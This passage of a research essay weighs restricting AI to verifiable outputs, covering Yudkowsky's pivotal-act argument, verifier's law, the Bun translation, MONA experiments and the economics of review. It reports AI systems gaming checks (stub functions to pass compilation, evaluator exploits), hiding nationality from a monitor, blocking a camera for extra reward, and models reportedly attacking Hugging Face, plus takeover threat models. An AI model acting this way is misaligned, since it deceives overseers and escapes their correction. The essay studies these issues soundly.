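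Kirchner and colleagues similarly distinguish between explanations of a model's reasoning, which describe how the model reached its answer whether or not the reasoning was sound, and legible solutions, which let a reader verify the answer without knowing how the model found it. Kim and Lee's translator could therefore justify an answer well even though it writes the justification after the solver has finished. The citations that helped people review debt claims worked the same way.

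How a model reached its answer still matters when people decide whether to trust it with the next task. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened. This helped explain the models' conduct, but physicists judging Christiano's accelerator need an argument they can break down until they can calculate or measure each part. If the design rests on many hunches, even an honest AI may have no such argument to give.

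## What capability would be given up?

If physicists reject every accelerator design that nobody can explain, they lose what they would have learned from the good ones. Researchers disagree about how much capability people would give up overall. Some think the restriction would rule out nearly everything that makes advanced AI worth having. Others point out that developers train AI most successfully on tasks with checkable answers, so the restriction would still allow much of what AI does well.

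### A company run on A/B tests

Christiano thought that people who relied on checkable quantities would fall badly behind. He imagined a company run entirely on A/B tests, which show different versions of a web page to different visitors and keep the one that brings in more clicks or sales. The company would improve everything it could measure this way while depleting the rest. Its code would become impossible to maintain, because tidy code doesn't immediately increase clicks or sales. It would lose its customers' goodwill, get into trouble with regulators and make no progress in research, and eventually nobody would want to work there.

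Christiano feared the same would happen to people who used AI only to pursue measurable goals. To plan well, they need to know whether they will really be in a good position next year. That depends on which technologies will matter, how politics will turn out and whether somebody is manipulating them. A capable AI might know a lot about these things, but much of it would be inaccessible information, and an AI trained to answer such questions might say whatever people find most believable.

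The argument depends on three conditions. People must care about things they can't check, such as whether their lives are going well. Knowledge of such things must give a competitive advantage. And somebody must be able to build AI that uses this knowledge to pursue an ambitious goal of its own. If all three hold, such AI could outcompete people and take over much of what they control. Christiano noted that a bad outcome is easier to reach than a good one, because it requires only that some ambitious goal be easy to score, such as making as many paperclips as possible, while people benefit only if an AI pursues human flourishing, which is very hard to score.

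His company is a fair warning against running everything by measurable goals, but the verification limit doesn't require that. Managers could give AI the checkable work and still make decisions about hiring, research and customers themselves. They would lose only the benefit of any better judgement the AI has on those decisions. While AI judges no better than they do, they would lose little and might even gain, but the loss would grow as AI improves.

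Rivals who ignored the limit would also find it hard to train an AI to protect goodwill without a way to measure it. They could reward the AI for profits over several years, which is slow, or hope that skills it learned on measurable tasks carried over.

A commenter on Christiano's argument suggested measuring resources in general, by how well someone could pursue many different goals from where they are now. Unmaintainable code and angry customers would then count as losses. Christiano agreed that this would be progress if people could measure it, but nobody can observe this quantity directly either.

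### Could people check a plan to save the world?

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes a more sweeping argument in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He thinks that soon after one developer has an AI able to destroy the world, several others will too. A careful developer would therefore have to use its AI for a "pivotal act", an action that would stop everyone else from building a dangerous system. His usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He doesn't recommend this and uses it only to show roughly how powerful the AI would need to be.

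Items 28 to 30 on the list argue that people couldn't check such an act beforehand:

- **Item 28:** The AI is smarter than people in the field where they use it and considers options they wouldn't. They can't go through all the possibilities it examined or foresee every consequence of its output.
- **Item 29:** An output has its effects only after passing through the real world, which nobody fully understands. People therefore can't tell from inspecting it whether the consequences will be good.
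- **Item 30:** A pivotal act that people can't already carry out must depend on something the AI has worked out and they haven't. If people can foresee every effect of an AI's plan, the AI is much weaker than they are in that field.

Yudkowsky concludes that no output exists which people could check and then safely use to save the world.

Item 28 is true, but people often don't need to retrace the AI's search. A program may try a million ways to fill in a sudoku, and the reader checks only the one it prints. Checking only the output works when people want an answer that meets a standard, which is mostly what safety requires. If they want the *best* answer, they also need to know that the AI didn't overlook a better one, and they usually can't know that.

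How strongly item 29 applies depends on how much of the world an output affects. A new tax system affects millions of people who will all react to it, and inspecting the law will not show how. A faster method for multiplying matrices does one defined job inside a computer, and people can test it there. The proof about the insulin pump falls in between, since it covers the dose but not an unusual patient.

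Item 30 seems too strong if it means that people can follow only plans they could have made themselves. A club chess player can follow a grandmaster's winning combination that she would never have found herself. Farquhar and colleagues expect overseers to find evaluating plans easier than creating and carrying them out, so they think an AI trained with MONA could still be far better than humans.

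But Yudkowsky is talking about foreseeing *every* effect of a plan, which he says people couldn't do even if the plan came from an equally clever human who wanted to fool them. This is a serious point because a plan to replace a bank's computer system, unlike a chess position, has thousands of places to hide a flaw. In the study by Wen and colleagues, reviewers missed about half of the wrong programs, even though the model that wrote them was small and had only learned to win approval.

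People can sometimes verify a result without understanding the plan that produced it. In another item on his list, Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They wouldn't see why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of physics they don't know. He uses this to argue that people might see a superintelligence's strategy and still not understand why it works. But if somebody built the machine, the thirteenth-century people could feel the cold air. They wouldn't learn that way whether the gas inside is poisonous, but they could run the machine for a year in a barn with no people in it and see whether the mice there died.

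The barn helps because a failure there harms no one and people can try again. Yudkowsky points out that people couldn't test a plan to destroy every GPU in the world this way, because others would notice the first attempt. His argument is therefore strongest against plans that people must carry out once, in the open world, and can't undo, and much weaker against machines and programs that they can test somewhere safe.

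The conclusion also assumes that a single enormous act has to secure the world. Yudkowsky says people have looked for a modest, safe act that would be enough, that nobody has found one, and that there is no reason to expect one exists. This challenges supporters of the limit but doesn't prove them wrong. Many checkable outputs might together achieve what none could alone, for instance by making important software very hard to attack. He would reply that none of this stops a careless developer six months later. If governments could stop that developer by ordinary means, people wouldn't need an AI to do it, and the restricted AI would only have to be useful enough to be worth having.

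### Capability grows where people can keep score

The argument that the loss would be modest starts with how developers train AI. Wei's proposed "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, they can check one in seconds, they can check many at once, the check closely tracks quality, and it shows which of two solutions is better. A model can make many attempts at such a task and learn something from each one.

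Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can suggest a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Wei expects AI to become much better at verifiable tasks than at others. If he is right, the domain version of the limit would mainly exclude AI from areas where it is weaker.

His main example is AlphaEvolve, a system that Google introduced in 2025. The user describes a problem in words and supplies a simple program that solves it badly and an evaluation function that scores any candidate. A language model then alters some of the better programs, the function scores the new versions, and the process repeats. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection. One of the paper's problems is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. A computer can easily confirm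 that the 11 fit without overlapping and measure the hexagon around them, so nobody has to know how the AI found the arrangement.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists more practical uses, including scheduling work in data centres, simplifying circuits in AI chips and making language models cheaper to train. It also notes that AlphaEvolve works only in fields where somebody can supply an evaluator. Even with an evaluator, AlphaEvolve sometimes raises the score without improving the solution, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use the system. For example, a program may return an unexpected type of data that causes the evaluation function to award a high score. The user then has to notice the error and rewrite the function.

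### How one engineer checked a million lines

A larger example is Bun, a set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs that people download more than 22 million times a month. Sumner (2026), who created Bun, describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he used AI to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects a kind of memory error he wanted to get rid of. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to translate its 535,496 lines, not counting comments. With a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, and up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, the job took 11 days in May 2026.

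The new version added more than a million lines. At one line a second, a person would need over 11 days without sleep to read them, as long as the whole translation took. Sumner therefore relied on several other checks:

- **Existing tests:** Bun's tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) calls this crucial to the project. On Linux alone, the tests made nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the new code only after every test passed on every platform, and he confirmed that none had been skipped.
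- **The compiler:** Rust's compiler reported about 16,000 errors at one stage, and the AI worked through them.
- **AI reviewers:** At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and their instructions were to assume it was wrong. In one case they found code that would have released the same piece of memory twice.
- **Human reading:** Sumner compared much of the new code with the old himself, and checked that the AI reviewers were catching real differences.

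He also had to correct the AI's behaviour. When he asked it to make all the code compile, it replaced some of the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, so he changed the instructions for the AI reviewers.

The checks missed some faults, and the Bun team later found and fixed 19 new bugs. One involved a line in the old program that both checked a condition and added a file to a list. Rust removes that kind of check from the version that users receive, so that version stopped adding the file, while the developers' own version kept the check and worked correctly. But the new program fixes 128 bugs from the old one. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on it since June, and Sumner writes that hardly anyone noticed the change.

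Sumner discloses that he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025. But the tests existed before the translation, and outsiders can run the result. The example is impressive but unusually favourable, because the old program already showed what the new one had to do and the Bun team had spent years writing tests. A team building something new would first have to decide what it should do and write the tests.

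### What verifier's law leaves out

Wei supports his law by observing that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to check. But researchers choose benchmarks because they are easy to check. Benchmarks therefore show that AI improves quickly on tasks people can score, but they would be a poor way to detect equally rapid progress on other tasks, such as giving wise advice.

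Skills also carry over from one task to another. Developers can train a model on mathematics and programming, and customers can then ask it about a divorce or a business plan. The limit applies to the tasks people use AI for, which can differ from those the law describes as easy to train on. The more a model's skills transfer to tasks nobody can check, the more capability would be lost under the limit.

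A check that is good enough for training may also be too weak for safety. A developer can tolerate an evaluation function that wrongly accepts one candidate in a thousand, since the model still learns from the other 999. That error rate may be too high when the check is relied on to block dangerous outputs.

### What MONA gave up

The closest thing to a direct experiment is Farquhar and colleagues' test, in three environments, of MONA, the training method that rewards an AI only for steps an overseer approves before seeing their results. In the programming exercise described earlier, the model trained with MONA had a lower measured score than the one trained ordinarily, but wrote better code.

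In the second environment, a model rewrote each loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time.

With ordinary training, the model learned to encode the applicant's nationality in its tone. One applicant, a teacher, earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The model praised her finances when the application said she was Welsh, but warned that she had very little money to spare when only her nationality was changed to English. The monitor did not detect this, and the model made more "correct" decisions than should have been possible without the nationality. With MONA, the model did about as well as it could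 without that information, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

The third environment was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a block going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera's view and then push in two blocks for double the reward. With MONA, the agent pushed in one block, as intended.

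In all three cases, MONA gave up reward that people didn't want the AI to earn. This is good evidence that the method can prevent cheating. But in each environment the way to a higher score was, by design, to cheat. None of them contained an honest strategy too clever for the overseer to recognise, like AlphaGo's Move 37. The experiments therefore can't show how many such strategies MONA would lose or how valuable they would be.

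In the grid experiment, adding random errors to the overseer's estimates made an agent that looked only one step ahead less reliable at the task. Letting the agent plan further ahead for rewards helped, but when it planned too far, it went back to blocking the camera. Even with large errors, the agent performed well without blocking it at some intermediate planning distance.

With the loans, the researchers tried to improve the overseer's estimates by using outcomes. They let a fixed copy of the model finish each case and based approval of the rewritten application on the result. The model went back to hiding nationality in the application's tone. MONA therefore depends on what overseers can judge in advance. Overseers could recognise more good strategies by asking a research team or setting up a prediction market, in which people bet on the outcome. But if the traders noticed the hidden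 nationality, they might bet that the application would score well, and the overseer would unknowingly approve the trick.

An overseer who approves a whole day's work at once, rather than in smaller steps, gives the AI more room to do something brilliant but also more room to cheat within that day. Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest step that people can evaluate accurately. That step may have to become very small as the AI becomes more capable.

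### Alignment research as the hard case

The restriction might be only temporary if AI could help people make more powerful AI safe. How much of this help the restriction would allow depends on how easily people can evaluate the research. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of work. Raising a measurable score is the easiest to evaluate, experimental science is harder, and conceptual work is the hardest.

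Developers can measure how often a model deceives its users and see whether a new method lowers the rate. In experimental science, somebody also has to judge whether an experiment was worth doing and what the results mean. Carlsmith credits science's good record to experiments and formal methods such as mathematics, and notes that fields without them struggle. Economists, for example, often can't run controlled experiments and have to rely on existing data.

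In conceptual work, such as philosophy, forecasts of the distant future and some political debate, people think and argue but never get to see the answer. Some alignment research is like this, such as working out what could go wrong with systems that don't exist yet. Researchers still disagree about which of this work is any good. Yudkowsky goes further, saying that a billion dollars would buy mostly noise because the whole alignment field can't recognise real progress when it happens.

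AI can already do a lot when its outputs are easy to verify. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents proposed training methods and data, tested them and used the scores to improve them. Anthropic reports that they found fixes for all ten without making the models less capable. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20 per cent. If a model had started at 60 out of 100 (an invented figure), the agents would have raised it to 94 and the humans to 68.

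The researchers also took some precautions against methods that raise the score without achieving what it is meant to measure. The best methods worked on tests that the agents hadn't used, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic has reported that its agents beat human researchers at another scored problem, training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one.

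This kind of research includes verification, so the limit would allow it. But Chen and colleagues chose these ten failures because public benchmarks already measure them, and they say it is hard to measure whether automation speeds up alignment research as a whole. A model that scores well on every test of deception may still deceive people in ways nobody has thought to test. Success on a model 4.7 times larger also does not show that a fix would work in a model far more capable than people, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky.

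By contrast, the AI agents that Kirgis and colleagues commissioned to write two papers worked on open-ended questions. They did the engineering well but drew conclusions that experts rejected. The studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but together they fit Wei's picture of AI that does best where it can measure its results. If that picture is right, excluding AI from conceptual research gives up fairly little today, since much of what it produced there would need redoing. The loss will grow if AI's judgement improves faster than people's ability to evaluate it.

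To improve people's ability to evaluate conceptual work, Carlsmith would have AI agents run large numbers of experiments on debate, AI critics and ways to see what is happening inside a model. People could then use the methods that work best. He is cautiously optimistic that building an AI as good as the top human alignment researchers won't require great conceptual advances that nobody can test, but he expects that making superintelligence safe will require more conceptual work. If better methods of evaluation don't arrive in time, people under the limit couldn't use AI for some of the research they need before they can relax it.

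The table below roughly estimates what capability would remain under the restriction. Here, an output counts as verifiable if people can check it dependably before it does harm, including through a safe trial.

| Type of task | How people could check it | Under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles and mathematics with an exact test, such as packing hexagons | A simple program tests the answer | Kept |
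| Translating existing software, such as Bun | The old program's tests, the compiler and reviewers | Kept |
| Improving a trustworthy score, such as a model's rate of deception | Tests that the AI didn't use while it worked | Kept |
| New software | Tests or proofs, once people have decided what the program must do | Kept at a cost: people must write the specification |
| Experimental science and new machines | Experiments and safe trials | Kept at a cost: work goes no faster than the trials |
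| Legal and medical advice | Sources and reasoning that an expert can follow | Kept at a cost: people discard good advice that the AI can't justify |
| Long tasks that people approve step by step | An overseer judges each step in advance | Kept at a cost: moves like Move 37 are lost |
| Philosophy, grand strategy and conceptual alignment research | Thought and argument, with no answer to compare | Mostly lost, unless evaluation improves |
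| Plans whose results take decades to appear, such as a national pension scheme | Waiting, which reveals mistakes too late | Mostly lost |
| Drastic, irreversible acts in the open world | No safe trial and no complete model | Lost |

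## What does checking cost in time and money?

Suppose an accountant takes five hours to write a report and one hour to check one. An AI drafts ten reports in a few minutes and gets eight right. She spends ten hours checking them all and another ten rewriting the two bad ones. That is 20 hours instead of the 50 she would have needed without the AI, so she works 2.5 times as fast.

In general, let the task take a person one unit of time, let checking take v, and let p be the probability that the AI succeeds. If people redo every failure by hand and the machine's own time is negligible, each task takes v + (1 − p) on average, so

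speed-up = 1 / (v + 1 − p)

For the accountant, v = 0.2 and p = 0.8. If the AI never made a mistake, she would still spend an hour checking each report, so she could work at most 5 times as fast. If the AI got fewer than one report in five right, it would slow her down.

Speeding up one stage of a job can save no more than the time that stage took. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to human effort in AI-assisted work. In an example from *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), producing a candidate design takes a fifth of the total time, so doing it 20 times faster makes the whole job only 1.235 times faster. People can sometimes finish sooner by checking one part while the AI works on the next, but they still spend as many hours checking.

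The formula understates the benefit of using the AI where people can repair a bad draft instead of starting again, and overstates it where they miss failures, because it assumes they notice every one. Under the formula, halving the accountant's checking time would raise her speed-up from 2.5 to 3.3, as would using an AI that got 90 per cent of the reports right. Once the AI is nearly always right, only faster checking can raise the speed-up much further.

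### Checking only a sample

If the accountant checks a random share s of the reports and sends out the rest unread, the formula becomes

speed-up = 1 / [s(v + 1 − p)]

If she checks a quarter of the reports, she works 10 times as fast, and with a perfect AI she could work 20 times as fast. But she never sees three quarters of the bad reports, so 15 per cent of the reports she sends out are wrong. The unchecked reports also fall outside the limit as defined here, because nobody has established that they are correct.

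Sampling is more useful for finding out how often an AI fails. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a standard rule of thumb. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below q, someone must check about 3/q outputs and find no errors, which means about 300 outputs for an error rate of 1 per cent. The result applies only to the same kind of task, and a new version of the AI would need new checks.

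Lijo, an independent researcher, also works out when an AI is good enough to leave unchecked. Suppose finding an error takes κ minutes on average, repairing it takes R minutes, and an error that slips through causes c minutes of trouble later. In his model, checking stops paying when the error rate falls below

κ / (c − R)

If checking an output takes 5 minutes, repairing an error takes 10 and missing one wastes ten hours, checking every output saves time only if the error rate is above about 0.85 per cent. Someone would need to check 352 outputs without finding an error to be confident that the AI's rate was below that. If a missed error wasted 10,000 hours instead, the threshold would be about one in 120,000, and they would need some 360,000 error-free checks. Sampling is therefore reasonable for product descriptions but a poor way to approve software for insulin pumps.

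### Savings on professional tasks

OpenAI's GDPval is a collection of tasks from 44 occupations, such as working out the profit and loss of a music tour. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) estimated what AI would save on 220 of these tasks. They used the same reasoning as the formula above but added the machine's time. Experts reported that a task took them 404 minutes on average, and graders took 109 minutes to assess a model's work, so v is about 0.27. The graders preferred GPT-5's work to a human expert's 39 per cent of the time, and the researchers used that figure as p.

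GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times faster than the experts. But if an expert reviewed each result and redid the ones that fell short, the speed-up was only 1.12 times, and the cost fell by a factor of 1.18. If the expert instead kept asking for new attempts until one was good enough, the factors were 1.39 for speed and 1.63 for cost. GPT-5 itself cost less than a dollar per task, whereas a review cost $86. The older GPT-4o won only 12.5 per cent of its comparisons, and an expert who tried it once on each task would have taken longer than one who didn't use it.

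These estimates are probably too low in one respect, because they count a result as a failure unless it beat the expert's. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing work, they most often judged it acceptable but weaker. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the time people normally spend reviewing each other's work. On the other hand, they don't count the cost of catastrophic mistakes, and experts labelled about 3 per cent of GPT-5's failures catastrophic. The 109 minutes is also uncertain, since it comes from graders comparing pieces of work, and someone who had to sign the result might take longer.

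GPT-5 is more than a year old, and better models win more of their comparisons. But with these review times, a model that won 80 per cent of them would make experts only about 2.1 times as fast. Lijo calculates that even a model that did perfect work at GPT-5's speed would make them only 3.6 times as fast.

The more recent *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) used recorded working times to compare experts who did the 220 GDPval tasks with and without AI. Those with AI took about 23 per cent less time on average, including the time they spent writing prompts, waiting, reviewing and correcting. Their work also seems to have been better, because an AI model working alone matched it only about half as often as it matched the unaided experts' work, as judged by another AI model. Where the AI did match the assisted experts, it took 84 per cent less time, but that figure excludes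 the human review needed to find out which tasks it had done well.

Comparing work done with and without AI is getting harder. An earlier METR trial found that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with the AI tools of early 2025. METR (2026) tried to update the result but decided that the new data were unreliable, mainly because many more developers refused to take part if they had to do some work without AI. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR still thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it used to.

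### Twice as many changes to review

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output by counting merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before anyone merges it into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

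The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. Human review became both rarer and thinner:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
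| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Reviewers were doing more work in total, but the amount of work to review grew faster. On these figures, roughly nine times as many pull requests as before received no human review. The company thus partly avoided the limit on speed by having people check a smaller share of the work, and much of it less closely.

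This did not cause an obvious fall in quality. Developers undid a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues consider this evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss many defects and give little indication of how hard the code will be to maintain. After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to a decision than the same developer's other pull requests in the same month.

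Developers chose when to start using AI, so the researchers can't be sure how much of the doubling AI caused. Their main, more cautious estimate is a 1.46-fold speed-up. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with no limit on what developers could spend on AI. Spending on Claude Code, one of the tools, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

Review has become less thorough at other organisations too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. Over time, reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code, whether or not AI had written it. Pull requests written with AI were typically 8.1 percentage points less likely to have a human review. However, this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so it may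 reflect the habits of a few very active people.

### From written code to released software

If people remain the slowest part of the process, a large increase in code should produce a much smaller increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Developers who adopted every type of AI coding tool made up to 180 per cent more commits, which are small, recorded sets of changes. They contributed to 50 per cent more projects but released only 30 per cent more software.

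The researchers attribute the gap to "human bottlenecks" and give reviewing pull requests and launching apps as examples. But they didn't measure time spent on review, so their results can't show how much of the gap review explains. Testing, design and deciding what is worth releasing may matter as much. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood quotes Demirer as saying that some bottlenecks are technical and mechanical tasks that AI isn't good at.

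To estimate how much the human stages limit the rest, Demirer and colleagues fitted a model of software production to the effects of autocomplete, an early tool that only suggests code as someone types. With their best-fitting values, unlimited work from one stage would raise the output of the next by at most 59 per cent if people put no more effort into that next stage. They call this exercise suggestive. They think the gap may narrow, because newer tools can prepare whole pull requests and may take over more of the later stages.

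### AI reviewers and shared blind spots

Developers can run an AI reviewer on every output for far less than a person would cost. On GDPval, OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts 66 per cent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues still don't consider the grader a full substitute for human experts. The grader was also judging which of two pieces of work was better, so its agreement with experts doesn't show how many errors it would catch.

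Suppose the accountant has 1,000 draft reports, of which 200 are wrong. An AI reviewer flags 90 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the correct ones, and she checks only the 260 it flags. She spends 260 hours checking and 900 hours rewriting the 180 wrong reports among them. She would have needed 5,000 hours to write all the reports herself, so she works 4.3 times as fast, and only 20 wrong reports get through.

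Now suppose half of the wrong reports contain mistakes that both AIs are prone to, and the reviewer misses all of these. It still flags 90 per cent of the other wrong reports, so 110 get through. But the accountant has fewer reports to check and rewrite, so her speed-up rises to 8.1. A firm that tracked only the hours saved would conclude that the reviewer that misses the shared mistakes was better.

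Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, reports that *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Christian Catalini and others, calls using AI to check AI a "tempting shortcut". If two systems share assumptions, they can reinforce each other's errors and give people false confidence. The size of this problem depends on how many errors the systems have in common, which a firm can estimate for its own work. If the accountant checked 100 randomly chosen reports that the AI reviewer had passed, she would expect to find about 3 bad ones in the first case and 13 in the second. This would take her 100 hours, and it works only if she can recognise the mistakes herself.

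An AI reviewer can also miss errors because it doesn't look for them. Lijo had a model check AI-written financial briefs, each containing nine figures, against the companies' official filings. When he told the model how often the drafts really contained errors, it let no wrong figures through. When he told it that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and missed an error in 22.5 per cent of the briefs. The experiment was small and used only one reviewing model, but it suggests that an organisation can lose much of the benefit of an AI reviewer by telling it that the work is probably fine.

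### Making each check cheaper

In Lijo's model of checking, a sensible reviewer spends less time on each output as the AI improves, and the share of outputs released with an error stays the same until the AI is good enough to leave unchecked. Until then, a better AI makes the work faster but no more accurate, whereas making errors easier to find improves accuracy too. In his example, halving the average time needed to find an error would halve the share of outputs released with one. This is only a model, and it assumes that reviewers know the AI's true error rate, but it gives organisations a reason to spend money on sources, tests and clear records of changes as well as on better AI.

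Writing a test takes much more time and money than rerunning it. Bun's existing tests, for example, also worked for the translated version. Machine-checked proofs can bring similar savings if someone can write the specification.

People can also spread the cost of one check over many users. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written study materials at a university, recommends that a named tutor check them before release, particularly on large introductory courses, where the cost per student is lowest. If a tutor spends two hours checking a worksheet for 400 students, that comes to 18 seconds per student. The study also advises universities to count checking as part of tutors' paid workload and to log the time tutors spend on it, so that they notice if that time starts to fall.

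New designs offer less scope for reuse. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), a paper on an AI agent that designs computer chips, calls human review "the major bottleneck". The only remedy it reports is for the human designers to think through the main constraints, such as power use and speed, before the agent starts. That may well save time overall, but it moves some of the work from checking the design to specifying it.

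### Choosing what to check

An organisation can also have people focus on checking the outputs where a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose a tenth of the accountant's reports go to a regulator. She checks all of these and a random tenth of the others, or 19 per cent in total, and works about 13 times as fast as she would by hand. If she catches every mistake in the reports she checks, about 16 per cent of all her reports still go out wrong, but none of those go to the regulator.

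*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends this approach for software. Automated monitoring picks out the cases that need human judgement, and a named person makes the final decision. The argument is sensible, but there is little evidence yet of how well the approach works with current systems. According to the book, nearly all the research on human oversight it draws on predates agents that work for long periods on their own.

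The method depends on knowing in advance which outputs are risky. The accountant can tell from the address which reports are for the regulator, but dangerous code doesn't always look important. One of the bugs in the new version of Bun came from a line that looked like a simple check. If the AI that wrote the code also rates its risk, it may misunderstand what the code does and rate a dangerous change as routine. He and his colleagues advise companies to decide beforehand which changes may skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

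## Would companies and users stay within the limit?

The software company that He and colleagues studied let many more code changes through without human review once its engineers were producing twice as much. Any company that promises to use AI only for work it can check will be similarly tempted to skip checks, because it pays for checking now, while the harm from a skipped check may come years later or fall on somebody else.

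### Four zones of work

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu compare two costs for each task to model when firms would give in to this temptation.

The *cost to automate* is what a firm pays to have a machine do the task:

cost to automate = H / [K × (A + P)]

H is the task's complexity, roughly the number of things someone would have to measure to do it well. K is computing power, A is public knowledge, and P is private data, such as a company's records of unusual cases. The cost falls as computing power and knowledge grow.

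The *cost to verify* is what the firm pays to have a person check the result:

cost to verify = w × t / S

Here t is the time it takes to find out whether the result is good, which is milliseconds for a mistake that a compiler catches and years for a venture capital investment. S is the checker's experience and w is her pay. Experience helps her foresee problems, but it also raises her pay. If she has twice a colleague's experience and earns three times as much, her checks cost one and a half times as much as his.

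A firm automates a task when the machine costs less than a person. It can afford to check the result when checking costs less than the most it would pay for safety. These two conditions divide work into four zones:

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

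As an invented example, suppose an economy has 100 tasks: 40 in the Safe Industrial Zone, 20 in the Runaway Risk Zone, 10 in the Human Artisan Zone and 30 in the Pure Tacit Zone. The *verifiable share* is the 40 per cent of tasks that are both cheap to automate and affordable to check. The *measurability gap* is the 60 per cent that are cheap to automate (40 + 20) minus the 50 per cent that people can afford to check (40 + 10), or 10 percentage points.

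The gap is smaller than the Runaway Risk Zone because the 10 artisan tasks, which no machine does cheaply, still count as work people can check. With 20 artisan tasks and 20 tacit ones, the gap would be zero, but firms would still be tempted to leave a fifth of all tasks unchecked. The size of the Runaway Risk Zone is therefore a better guide than the gap to how hard the limit would be to keep.

The limit would confine AI to the Safe Industrial Zone, but Catalini, Hui and Wu expect firms to use AI in the Runaway Risk Zone too, because they save on wages at once and may never pay for the mistakes. In one of their examples, an AI tutor gives pupils the answers. Satisfaction scores go up, and the school may not find out for years how little the pupils learned. In another, an automated hedge fund makes steady profits until a risk that nobody measured wipes it out. The economists call the harm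 from such work a "Trojan Horse" externality. An externality is a cost that falls on people who didn't cause it.

The economists also expect the gap to widen. When firms automate routine work, junior staff lose the practice that would have made them good checkers. Senior staff who correct an AI's mistakes produce the data that developers use to automate more of their work. They think realistic simulations could train new checkers instead, and better tools for inspecting an AI's work could make checking cheaper.

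The model isn't calibrated to real data, so it can't be used to estimate how big the Runaway Risk Zone is or how quickly it will grow. Its formula for the cost of verifying also depends heavily on how long people must wait to find out whether work is good, and tests and machine-checked proofs can greatly shorten that wait for some kinds of work. If AI cut the cost of checking work as quickly as the cost of doing it, the zone might not grow at all. The model does explain well why a sensible firm might leave work unchecked even when it knows some of it is bad.

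### Who pays for an unchecked mistake?

Suppose a firm sells AI-written surveys to people who are buying a house. Having a surveyor check one costs £20. One unchecked survey in 100 misses a serious fault, which costs the buyer £5,000, but the contract limits the firm's share of that to £500. On average, then, skipping the check costs the firm

0.01 × £500 = £5

The firm saves £15 on each survey by not checking. But each unchecked survey does £50 of harm on average, so the firm and its customers together lose £50 to save £20. The firm would check if it had to pay for all the harm, or for any share of the £5,000 above £2,000.

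These calculations assume that the surveyor catches every fault. If he catches only a share d of them, a check prevents £50 × d of harm, so even under full liability it is worth its £20 cost only if d is above 40 per cent. A firm with poor checkers might save money by skipping the check and compensating its customers for the harm. It could also find a cheaper or better check, or stop selling the surveys.

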